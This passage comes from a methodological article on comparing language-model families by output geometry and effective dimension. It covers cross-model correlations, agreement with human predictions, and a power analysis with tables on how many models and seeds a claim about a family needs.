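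The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for outputs, compared with 0.62 for activations in the middle layer and 0.61 for those in the last layer. To check that tokenisation wasn't responsible, Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text. The correlation between models with different tokenisers was still 0.91.

Picozzi also compared next-word predictions from models in seven families with 1,726 human predictions, after sorting both into the same 65 outcomes. The leading directions of variation in the models' predictions captured the structure of the human ones better than random subspaces did. The lower confidence bound on this advantage was above zero in six of the seven families. In a separate test on new human responses, a correction learned only from model predictions improved the score by 0.020 to 0.051 nats (a unit of log-probability) for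 six of the seven families and worsened it by 0.003 nats for Qwen2.

These results support the claim that several families share much of the structure. They are much weaker evidence that the remaining family is different. A lower bound below zero means that the data don't establish an advantage, but there may still be one. The test uses only 65 broad outcomes, so it can't show whether models and people agree on individual words. Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat.

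Differences in prediction error could also be mistaken for differences between families. Picozzi found that models with lower prediction error agreed more closely with human word choices. A relation fitted only to Pythia models predicted the agreement for OLMo checkpoints and five other models, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers could use a similar curve to account for this, by checking whether a family lies above or below the value expected for its prediction error.

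Even a difference that remains after this adjustment might come from the training data. Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of artificial languages with known statistics. At matched accuracy, changing the language changed the output geometry almost exactly as expected, while changing the architecture had hardly any effect. Commercial model families differ in both training data and architecture, so comparing them can't separate the two causes.

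Output geometry has its own count of dimensions, and Picozzi defines it as

N(α) = Σ λₖ/(λₖ + α)

where λₖ measures how strongly direction k affects the output and α sets how strong an effect must be to count. A direction with λₖ much larger than α adds almost 1, and one with λₖ much smaller adds almost 0. The result depends on α, so every model needs the same relative setting.

The evenness of a model's next-token probabilities predicts much of this count. In a comparison of 14 models, a formula based only on those probabilities predicted the count more accurately in all seven families than one that also used the unembedding vectors. A family could therefore have a higher count just because its predictions are less certain.

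### How many runs, and of what?

Suppose the counts average 12 in one family and 15 in another, with four training seeds each and a standard deviation of 4 between seeds. The standard error of the difference is

√(4²/4 + 4²/4) ≈ 2.8

The observed difference of 3 is about one standard error, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 10. The data are compatible with no difference or with one three times as large as observed.

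To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 at the usual 5 percent significance level, each family needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4²/3² ≈ 28 seeds

With four seeds each, the chance is below 20 percent. Few developers will train a large language model 28 times. Running the search 28 times on one model takes less compute, but it only measures how much the search's results vary on that model.

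Retraining one model many times doesn't solve the problem either, because models within a family differ in size and version. Suppose their true counts have a standard deviation of 3, in addition to the seed standard deviation of 4. With m models per family and n seeds per model, the standard error of the difference between families is

√(2 × (3²/m + 4²/(mn)))

More seeds shrink only the second term. The table shows different ways to divide 28 runs per family.

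| Models per family | Seeds per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.3 |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3, we need a standard error of about 1.07. With one model per family, the standard error never falls below 4.2, however many seeds we add. To reach 1.07, we would need 16 models per family, even with unlimited seeds. To compare only two particular models, we can ignore the variation between models, but then the conclusion applies only to those two.

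Related models also provide less evidence than independent ones. In Guda's table, Mixtral and the two GPT-OSS models have the three highest values for S, for F and for D on open-ended prompts. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. If the ten models were independent, the probability that three chosen in advance would take the top three places in a given column by chance would be 1 in 120. But the two GPT-OSS models share a developer and a recipe. If we treat each family as one unit, there are six families, and the probability that two chosen in advance would take the top two places by chance is 1 in 15.

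Picozzi compares the two formulas for the effective dimension across 2,688 combinations of model and context, but rightly treats the seven families as the units of the test. If neither formula were better, one chosen in advance would win in all seven families with a probability of 1/2⁷, or 1/128. With only four families, the probability of winning in all of them would be 1/16, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

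### Which comparisons are safe

Claiming only that one family has a higher count than another is reasonably safe if the order holds for every reasonable choice of estimator, threshold, prompt set, depth and seed. The order should also hold across several separately trained models in each family, after matching or adjusting for intact accuracy. If it depends on one of these choices, the claim has to specify that choice. A count from one model, however precise, can't support a claim about its family.

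| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D does not grow in proportion to width in tuned models | Holds in all three tuned pairs that differ in width, on both prompt sets | Reasonably safe |
| GPT-OSS has a higher D than Gemma | Reverses between prompt sets | Unsafe without naming the prompts, and needs more models |
| Mixture-of-experts models have higher counts | Holds in three of four columns, but for only two families | A hypothesis to test |
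| Qwen needs more directions for logic than Gemma | One model per family, and both counts are upper bounds | Unsafe |
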